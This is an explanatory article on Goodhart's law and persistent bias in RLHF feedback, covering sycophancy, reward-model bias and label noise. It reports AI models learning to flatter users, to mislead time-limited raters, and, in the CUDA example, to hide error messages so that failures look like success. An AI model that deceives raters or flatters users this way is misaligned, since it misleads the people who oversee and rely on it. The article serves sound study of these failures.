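# Biased feedback and Goodhart's law: when optimising a signal departs from the true objective

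## The objective, the signal and the feedback channel

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people optimise for it. It began as a remark about monetary policy in the 1970s. In machine learning, engineers ordinarily build systems by optimising a measure. An engineer who wants a language model to give good answers cannot write down what a good answer is, but can rate or test answers and adjust the model to raise the scores. This works to the extent that the scores agree with what the engineer wanted. Random errors in the scores mostly average out over many examples, but errors that are always in the same direction do not, so the model learns them.

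The true objective is what the trainer wants from a system's behaviour, whether or not anyone can measure it. The signal is the number or label that training uses in its place, such as a rating, a preference between two answers, or a pass or fail. The feedback channel is the process that turns behaviour into a signal, including who or what the judge is, what the judge sees, and how the judgement is recorded. A rater who sees a program's output but not its code, and who can only click "better" or "worse", is part of a different channel from a colleague who reads the code and writes a review, even if the two have identical taste.

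### True value, persistent bias and random error

Write x for a prompt, the text that a user sends, and y for a response to it. Then

signal(x, y) = V(x, y) + b(x, y) + ε

where V is the true value of the response, b is the persistent bias and ε is the random error. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, split feedback into the same three terms. Random error is the part that changes when someone judges the same response again, because a rater was tired, say, or misread a line. Over many judgements of one response it averages to zero. Persistent bias is what the averaging leaves behind, the gap between the average judgement and the true value.

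In this form, the equation assumes very little, because for any V on the same scale as the signal, one can define b as the average signal minus V, and ε as the remainder. Whether b does harm depends on how it varies. A generous rater who adds half a point to every response does no harm, because training compares responses with one another and the half point cancels out. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that adding a constant to a reward does not change which behaviour is optimal. A bias that depends only on the prompt is also harmless, because the responses being compared all answer the same prompt. Bias does harm when it depends on the response, so that one kind of answer regularly scores above its true value and another kind does not.

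Whether an error counts as bias or as random error also depends on the channel. If one rater judges everything, that rater's fondness for bullet points is a persistent bias. In a large pool where as many raters dislike bullet points as like them, the same fondness averages out. A fondness that most of the pool shares stays in the average however many raters the trainer hires. Ghasemi and Crowley accordingly give each evaluator a separate bias, and distinguish truthful evaluators, whose bias is near zero, from sycophantic ones, who reward whatever confirms the learner's existing inclinations, and adversarial ones, who penalise the right behaviour. (They count lazy annotators who reward shortcuts as adversarial, which stretches the word.)

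Suppose a user states a false belief and asks the assistant a question that rests on it. The assistant can correct the belief or agree with it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this choice and uses "sycophancy" for agreement with the false belief. Let a correcting answer have a true value of 1.0 and an agreeing answer 0.4, since an agreeing answer may still help with the rest of the question. Raters add 0.8 to the value of an agreeing answer and nothing to that of a correcting one. Before training on this signal, the assistant agrees 30% of the time.

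| | Correcting answer | Agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Persistent bias | 0 | 0.8 |
| Signal | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Frequency before training on the signal | 70% | 30% |

The numbers are invented and leave out random error, as if a great many raters had judged each answer. The signal ranks the two answers in the wrong order, even though every rater may be careful and consistent.

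### How training uses the signal

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. To train it, an engineer chooses a loss, a formula whose value is large when the model's output is far from the target and small when it is close. An optimiser then changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, the response receives a reward, and the optimiser raises the probability of responses that received more reward than the others. The two procedures are mathematically similar, since maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative, but the first requires the trainer to supply a target for every example, while the second requires a way to reward responses.

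The policy is the rule that gives each possible response its probability. The base policy is the policy before anyone optimises it against the signal. In the example, the base policy agrees 30% of the time.

People judge too slowly to score every response that reinforcement learning produces, so trainers build a substitute. A reward model is a model that learns from human or AI judgements to predict the signal for new responses; *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as a "learned judge". The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. To get from comparisons to scores, trainers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores r into a probability of winning:

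P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the response the rater chose. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that minimising this loss means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. This moves the predicted win rates towards the win rates in the data, whatever the raters' reasons for choosing.

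Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, joins these pieces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual three steps. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the result serves as the base policy. Raters then compare responses, and the trainer fits a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

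average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single prompt, the divergence is the sum over all responses of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the new policy and π₀ is the base policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts weight on responses that the base policy rarely gives. The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where there is some evidence to support the reward model's predictions.

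Shapira and colleagues call β the tilt strength. With a larger β, the penalty counts for less and training pushes harder towards high reward. The textbook just mentioned and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) instead use β for the weight on the penalty, so a larger β in those works means a weaker push towards high reward. Below, β always means the tilt strength.

A trainer can also use a reward model without changing any parameters. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy produces N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Raising N has much the same effect as raising β. Both measure optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a policy is pushed towards high scores.

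For mathematics and code, an automatic checker, often called a verifier, often replaces the reward model. It is a program or model that marks a response right or wrong, for instance by running unit tests or comparing a final answer with a stored one. A checker can err by accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. Youden's index J combines both error rates into one number, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has J = 0.

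### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The worry about using a measure for control is much older than RLHF. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, raised it in a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar remark about social indicators, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that he arguably made the point first.

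Manheim and Garrabrant offer what these formulations lack, a mechanism. They describe four ways in which optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019). In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the optimiser intervenes in a way that breaks the link, as when a teacher raises grades by rewriting them. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the choice of proxy.

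This scheme has no separate category for persistent bias. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so a state with a very high proxy value tends to have high noise too. If the noise is random error, a trainer can reduce it by collecting more judgements of the same response. If it is persistent bias, collecting more judgements only measures it more precisely. The causal variant can also take the form of a bias. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting answers by that model's scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In the notation above, b rises with length. The same paper set aside the adversarial variant on the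 grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that its scaling laws might break down for models that could.

### Two early statements about biased feedback

Bias in human judgement makes it hard for a machine to infer what a person wants from what the person does. Paul Christiano's 2015 post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* argues that this problem remains unsolved even if the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. A perfectly accurate model of the person also reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better, the machine needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair", and predicting the behaviour more accurately does not provide it.

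The simple error models then in use either added Gaussian noise to the observations or assumed that people choose at random, with better actions more likely. Such models have a noise term ε but no bias term b. Christiano objected that people are not rational agents with noise added. He allowed that in narrow domains people behave approximately rationally and a simple error model is approximately right. He suggested that driving from one place to another might be such a task, but that designing a city or running a company probably is not.

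Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the point to ratings in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." A learner that predicts the ratings as well as possible therefore learns to predict the errors too, and acquires an inaccurate description of what people prefer. He also makes a far stronger claim, that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the ratings would kill the raters. That claim requires further premises about how capable the system is and which outcomes produce the most extreme ratings, so one can reject it and still accept that raters make predictable errors.

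### The argument in premises

The reasoning common to these statements is short enough to number.

1. Training selects for the signal: it makes behaviour more probable when that behaviour earns a higher signal than the alternatives.
2. The signal differs from the true objective by a bias that depends on the behaviour.
3. Therefore training also selects for the bias.

Let A be the policy that does best when the reward is V + b, and B the policy that does best when the reward is V alone, under the same KL penalty. By definition, A scores at least as well as B on the first reward, penalty included, and B scores at least as well as A on the second. When the two inequalities are added, the true values and penalties cancel, so the average bias under A is at least as large as the average bias under B. This holds for any raters and any shape of bias, provided that training reaches the optimum in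 both cases.

But the comparison is with a policy that someone had trained on the true objective. It is not a comparison with the base policy, and it leaves open whether sycophancy, or any other behaviour that the bias favours, becomes more common than it was before training. If the true value of correcting a user outweighs what raters add for agreement, training reduces agreement, only by less than it should. Shapira and colleagues found both cases. For each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When they then applied best-of-N, agreement rose with N on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and fell on the prompts where it favoured correction. The example of the false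 belief, with its 1.2 against 1.0, thus stands for a substantial minority of such prompts. (These scores give only the sum of value and bias. A prompt on which correction wins may involve no bias at all, or a bias that was too small to matter.)

The conclusion also doesn't settle how much damage the bias does. Ghasemi and Crowley study this in terms of regret, the total shortfall compared with always taking the best action. They prove that if the action with the best signal is not the action with the best true value, a learner whose regret on the signal grows more slowly than the number of choices it makes will suffer regret on the true reward that grows in proportion to that number. In their setting, a bias does no lasting harm if the best action still has the best signal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the damage also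 depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Depending on this tail, heavy optimisation of the measure may be merely useless for the goal or may actively harm it.

Premise 1 is the safer premise, but it has limits. Shapira and colleagues explicitly analyse an ideal case with unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, whereas real training stops short of the optimum. Selection can also only amplify behaviour that already occurs, so a bias towards agreement could not increase agreement with false beliefs in an assistant that never agreed with them to begin with. And the premise is about which behaviour becomes probable in training, which does not imply that the trained system adopts the signal as a goal and pursues it in new situations. Yudkowsky himself denies that inference in item 16 of the list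 that MIRI published, because natural selection optimised human beings for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue it. The argument above does not rely on that inference, only on the claim about behaviour in training.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is an empirical claim about a particular feedback channel. The premise is false for a proof checker that accepts all and only valid proofs, and for raters whose biases cancel out on average. It is nearly false in the narrow domains that Christiano had in mind. For any other channel, whether the premise holds depends on what the judges see, what they tend to favour, and whether they favour the same things.

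## Where persistent bias in feedback comes from

Bias can enter at each step in turning a response into a feedback signal. A rater sees some part of the response, checks it as far as time allows, likes some things more than others, and may not give feedback at all. Often a model does the judging instead, which can also introduce bias.

### What the rater can see

Someone who rates a software assistant usually sees a summary or a log, and little of what the assistant did in the background. For example, ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages ChatGPT read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of the behaviour they judge. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. The bias b is this apparent value minus the true value.

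In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10 if it succeeds but loses 5 if it fails. The assistant can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages. If it hides a failure this way, the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the assistant had stopped after installing them. The rater dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure loses one extra point. Let q be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows only the drivers.

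| After the drivers, the assistant ... | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| installs CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| fails and shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| fails and hides the error | −5 | 1 − 6q |
| stops | 1 | 1 − 6q |

Hiding the error looks better than showing it whenever 1 − 6q is greater than −4, so the rater must be more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure of a cover-up before showing the error looks better. At q = 0.2, a hidden failure worth −5 appears to be worth −0.2. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that raters overestimate the trained policy more than the truly best policy, and the trained policy looks better to them as a result.

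Making raters more suspicious does not solve the problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. A rater with q = 0.9 estimates the value of stopping at −4.4, which is worse than a visible failure. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows raters that it is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, in which the policy gives up true value so that raters underestimate it less. A milder case is an assistant that prints a long log nobody wants to read, because raters take silence to mean that it skipped the work.

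Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur if training on such feedback finds a policy that looks best, and the truly best policy does not look as good. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. So if a policy is worse than the truly best one but looks better, its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

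The result depends on the rater's belief staying fixed while the policy changes. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and how its environment responds could calculate the policy's average value without looking at any log, and the bias would vanish. Real raters don't know this much, but they may become warier after catching a few hidden errors. The experiments in the paper use simulated raters and tiny environments, so they show that a partial view can produce these failures, but not how common they are.

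### What the rater can check

A rater who can see everything may still not have time to examine it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people misjudge a model's work under a time limit, before and after RLHF. In the reading task, raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They could see the passage, about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's argument for its choice. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The reference answers came from people without a time limit. Three to five readers worked on each question, and each programming problem had an average of 34 tests.

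The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing platform Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rater error, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model for general chat | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
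| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, raters approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models had barely become more accurate. The raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the rater wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

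Later work casts doubt on what this shows about RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, so the policy could seldom find the right answer. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could only favour arguments that sounded right. When they repeated the reading experiment with full stories, a newer language model and the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and they saw no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward.

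Truncation may not be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, the policy learned little, yet its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They also did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose prompts were cut off in roughly a third of cases. The error rates are therefore still good evidence of how people judge difficult work in a hurry, but they are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF worsens those errors. The flawed reward model is also a good example of the previous problem, since it judged answers about a story it had no access to.

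### What the rater likes

Raters would still have tastes even with full information and unlimited time. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for these tastes in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changes the chance that raters prefer a response, with the other features held constant. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

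Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful responses. But no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which is a lead of 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model. In the invented example of the false belief, raters added 0.8 for agreement. That is more than three times the largest average effect in these data, though the effect may be much larger than average on some prompts.

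Agreeing with a user is a bias only when the user is wrong, and the regression does not separate those cases from ones where the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) does separate them. A language model first classified each user's claim, for instance as valid, invalid or contested, and then scored how far each response agreed with it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response agreed more than the other response, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

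| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in the older data was therefore a preference for agreeing with people who were right, which belongs to V rather than b. The preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims is large in one dataset, small in another and slightly reversed in the third. This finding is much narrower than the common view that people reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims can still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward, which it may then apply to false claims.

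A finished model may be sycophantic even if its raters did not like sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only 4 of the 9 combinations of model family and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. In all nine, the model already had at least 92% of its later sycophancy score when it had learned only from ordinary text and example answers. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models trained only on ordinary text rarely abandoned a stated answer when a user objected, whereas every later checkpoint did. This conflicts with the high scores that Yang and colleagues report for models at that stage on a similar test. But some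 of the later checkpoints had been trained further only by imitating example answers, so rater preferences need not be the origin of the sycophancy in either study.

The evidence on confidence and length is thinner. Assertiveness was among the 23 features, so the 6-point ceiling applies to it too. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive or long. Preferences for the two are also hard to separate. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty shortened a small model's responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered open factual questions less accurately. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged. The reward model evidently scored confident answers well, but this became visible only once length was penalised. The experiment does not show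 how much the people behind the data liked confidence.

### Who answers

Paid annotators judge whatever responses they are given, but users of a product choose whether to rate a response, and those who do may differ from those who don't. This selection effect can bias the signal even if every rating accurately reports what the user thought.

Suppose that 1,000 users are corrected about something they believed, and 800 of them find the correction useful. Satisfied users seldom leave a rating, so only 2% of the 800 click thumbs-up, while 10% of the 200 annoyed users click thumbs-down. The trainer receives 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, an approval rate of 44%. Another 1,000 users receive an answer that agrees with them, which only 600 find useful. Flattered users are keener to respond, so 5% of the 600 click thumbs-up, while 2% of the other 400 click thumbs-down. The trainer receives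 30 positive ratings and 8 negative ones, an approval rate of 79%. These numbers are invented, but the less useful answer can get the higher approval rate whenever users' urge to respond depends on the kind of answer. Sampling ten times as many users would give the same two percentages.

Clicks have this problem too, and they record only what people chose from the options a system showed them, with no information about what it left out. Lang and colleagues note this limitation in recommendation systems. Clicks also come early, just as people who thank an assistant for its advice have usually not yet acted on it.

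In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. Chandna and colleagues, though sceptical about the reading experiment, accept that production systems have learned to mislead people. They blame optimisation of user feedback, which they distinguish from the annotator feedback in a standard RLHF pipeline. The GPT-4o episode shows that bias in user feedback can reach a widely used product, but it doesn't show how much of the bias came from selection and how much from users' taste for agreement, because a thumbs-up combines the two.

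The comparison of datasets suggests the same, though it cannot separate the possible explanations either. A visitor to Chatbot Arena judges answers to their own question, while a crowdworker for HH-RLHF plays the part of a user and has less at stake. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when the user's claim was of little consequence to 16.3 when the stakes were high. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people want agreement most when the matter is real and their own. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so this is only one possible explanation.

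### AI judges

A model that judges responses doesn't get tired or take offence at a correction. But it sees only what the trainer gives it, and its preferences come from its training and its instructions, usually a rubric that lists what to reward.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a well-meant rubric can produce sycophancy. From 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with AI systems, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic responses, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they wrote one rubric that emphasised it and one that suppressed it, and used each rubric to train a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained to suppress them. When the values were drawn at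 random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that a rubric's wording can introduce bias, but the 2.95-point difference comes from one small model and from values selected to produce the effect.

Sharma and colleagues found an earlier sign of this. They modified the input to the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, adding text in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-N sampling gave more truthful responses with this change than without it. The preference model could apparently distinguish truthful answers already, but gave them too little weight when the user hadn't explicitly asked for them.

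A judge may also favour a certain style, such as headings and lists, or text from its own model family (self-preference). In reinforcement learning, the competing responses to a prompt all come from one policy, so a fixed bonus for the judge's own family cancels out like the generous rater's half point, though it distorts comparisons between models from different families. A style bonus matters more for training because it varies from response to response, so the policy can learn to produce the favoured style.

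Recent judges can be accurate on a well-specified question. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built to detect inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 responses, or 92%. But it had detailed definitions and worked examples, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Agreement with people is also a limited test, because it cannot reveal errors that the model and the people share.

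### Which errors a second rater would share

Trainers often check a judgement by asking a second rater. This helps only if the second rater, working independently, would not make the same mistake. In the programming data from Wen and colleagues, two people's ratings of the same program had a correlation of 0.63, but a person's rating had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If raters made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two of them would be about 0.49 squared, or 0.24. The observed correlation is far higher, which suggests that raters largely made their mistakes on the same programs. A second opinion under the same ten-minute limit would have caught few of these errors, though an expert without a time limit might have caught most of them.

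Missing information is worse in this respect, because raters who see the same log can't tell a hidden failure from an assistant that stopped early, however expert they are. They may guess differently, but averaging their guesses doesn't reliably help. In the CUDA example the apparent value is 1 − 6q, so averaging over a trusting rater and a suspicious one gives the value for their average suspicion, which is closer to the truth only by luck. To avoid the error, a rater needs access to more than the log.

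Whether a second rater helps correct a bias in taste depends on where that rater comes from. Another crowdworker from the same pool will probably share the pool's tastes, but one from a different pool may not. For example, the preference for responses that agree with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena did not appear among Community Alignment's annotators. An AI judge is an extreme case of a narrow pool. Running the same model again with the same rubric leaves its bias intact, whereas changing the rubric or the model may remove part of it.

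Selection is the only source of bias that a second rater can avoid without more knowledge, more time or different preferences. To avoid it, the trainer can pick a user at random who answers whether or not the response provoked any feeling. Another volunteer wouldn't help, because volunteers are all selected in the same way.

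## What a learner takes from biased feedback

A trainer who hires more raters from the same pool reduces the random error in the signal but not the bias that the pool shares. The arithmetic is simplest for a single response that n raters have scored. Suppose the trainer replaces the scores with one number f, chosen to minimise the squared loss, which is the average of (signal − f)². This average splits into two parts:

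average of (signal − f)² = variance of the scores + (mean score − f)²

Only the second part depends on f, and it is zero when f equals the mean score. Random error averages to zero, so as n grows, the mean score, and therefore the fitted value, approaches V + b, the true value plus the bias.

For finite n, the expected squared distance between f and V is b² + σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the random error. With b = 0.2 and σ = 1, this gives:

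| Ratings | Error from bias | Error from random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0404 |
| 250,000 | 0.04 | 0.000004 | 0.040004 |

The first hundredfold increase in data halves the error, and the second makes almost no difference. If the trainer could find 25 raters with the same random error but no bias, their expected squared error would be 0.04, at least as low as any number of biased ratings could achieve.

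Few datasets contain many ratings of the same response. A reward model has to predict the signal from the text, so it averages over responses that it treats as alike. Whether a rating error acts as bias or random error therefore also depends on which differences the learner can detect. If a rater is harsher in the morning but the text doesn't indicate when it was rated, the reward model cannot fit the harshness, so the effect averages out. A bonus for agreeing with the user does not average out, because a language model can distinguish agreement from correction.

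### Pairwise comparisons

The Bradley-Terry loss has the same property. If raters choose y over y′ with probability P, the best-fitting scores differ by log(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds that they choose y.

In the earlier false-belief example, the agreeing answer had a signal of 1.2 and the correcting answer 1.0. If raters choose as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, the agreeing answer wins 55% of comparisons. It would win only 35% if they judged by true value alone. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model scores the agreeing answer 0.2 higher, which is the true difference of −0.6 plus the bias of 0.8.

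Real prompts have many possible agreeing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues pair each agreeing answer with each correcting one and take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. They then average these log-odds, weighting each answer by how often the base policy writes it. When the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreement earns a higher average reward than correction if and only if this average is positive.

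A reward model can give agreement a lower average score than correction even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. The average is negative because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

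The result also holds if the formula differs modestly from the raters' behaviour. Suppose every such comparison has a win rate between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model is wrong about these rates by 1 percentage point on average. Shapira and colleagues' bound then implies that the learned reward gap is at most 0.01/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.11, below the average log-odds. If that average is 0.2, agreement is still guaranteed to earn more reward. If the model is wrong by 2 points, the gap could be as much as 0.22 below the average, so the guarantee no longer holds.

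### Which label errors do harm

With yes/no labels, some errors do no lasting harm even when they are frequent. Suppose each label marks an answer as right or wrong, and the learner accepts an answer if it expects the label "right" more than half the time. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse labels that flip at random, at one rate for right answers and another for wrong ones. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, given its content. Let u be the share of wrong answers that raters mark right, and v the share of right answers that they mark wrong. Then

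chance of the label "right" = u + (1 − u − v) × p

The factor 1 − u − v is Youden's index J for the raters. The learner accepts an answer when the left side is above one half, which means p is above (½ − u)/(1 − u − v).

If the two flip rates are equal and below one half, this threshold is exactly ½, the same as with perfect labels, so the best rule stays the same even when 40% of labels are wrong. At that error rate, the trainer needs roughly 25 times as much data, because the average difference between the labels of right and wrong answers shrinks to a fifth of its size and random error falls only with the square root of the sample size.

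Unequal flip rates move the threshold at which the learner accepts an answer. If raters mark 30% of wrong answers right and 10% of right answers wrong, the learner accepts any answer with more than a one-in-three chance (0.2/0.6) of being right. If the two rates are swapped, the threshold rises to two in three. The shift affects only answers the learner is unsure about. A learner that can tell for certain whether an answer is right makes no mistakes in either case, because raters still label most right answers right and most wrong answers wrong.

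An acceptance rate of 30% for wrong programs is realistic, since Wen and colleagues' raters accepted about that share before RLHF. After RLHF, they accepted 47.9%. The threshold at that rate would be 5%, if raters also marked 10% of right programs wrong. If they accepted 50% of wrong programs, the threshold would be zero and the learner would accept everything.

A trainer who knows the two flip rates can undo the shift. In the example, an answer with an even chance of being right is labelled "right" 60% of the time, so the learner should accept an answer only if its predicted chance of getting that label is above 60%. Natarajan and colleagues prove that reweighting the loss to make the same correction recovers the correct rule. Their methods reached more than 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted.

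This correction assumes that the flip rates are the same for all right answers and for all wrong ones. Suppose instead that raters are easily taken in by a confident tone:

| Tone of the answer | Wrong answers marked right | Right answers marked wrong | What the learner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60% | 10% | Every answer |
| Hesitant | 10% | 10% | Answers more likely right than wrong |

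If 40% of the wrong answers are confident, the average flip rates are again 30% and 10%, but the learner now accepts every confident answer, including those certain to be wrong, and judges the hesitant ones correctly. A trainer who knows only the averages and raises the cut-off to 60% still accepts every confident answer with any chance of being right, and now rejects hesitant answers with less than a 62.5% chance.

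Biased feedback also changes how the answers rank. Here a confident answer that is certainly wrong is labelled "right" 60% of the time, while a hesitant answer with a 60% chance of being right gets that label 58% of the time. With uniform flip rates, the answer most likely to be right is still the most likely to be labelled "right", so a trainer who only ranks answers loses nothing.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) reaches the same conclusion in general form. Its example is a model that learns to predict cancer from biomarkers, using diagnoses that are sometimes wrong. The effect of these errors depends on how the chance of each diagnosis varies with the biomarkers, so it can't be determined from the overall number of errors alone.

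### Biased gradients

So far the learner has found the exact minimum of its loss. A real optimiser approaches the minimum in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Biased labels make this a biased estimate of the gradient the trainer wanted. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, study updates of the form

new parameters = old parameters − γ × (true gradient + bias + random error)

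where γ is the step size. Take a model with one parameter θ and a true loss of ½θ², so that the best value is 0 and the true gradient is θ. If the bias subtracts 0.2 from every gradient, the updates stop at θ = 0.2, where the true gradient and the bias cancel. The true loss there is 0.02. Smaller steps only make the optimiser slower to arrive, and further steps leave it where it is.

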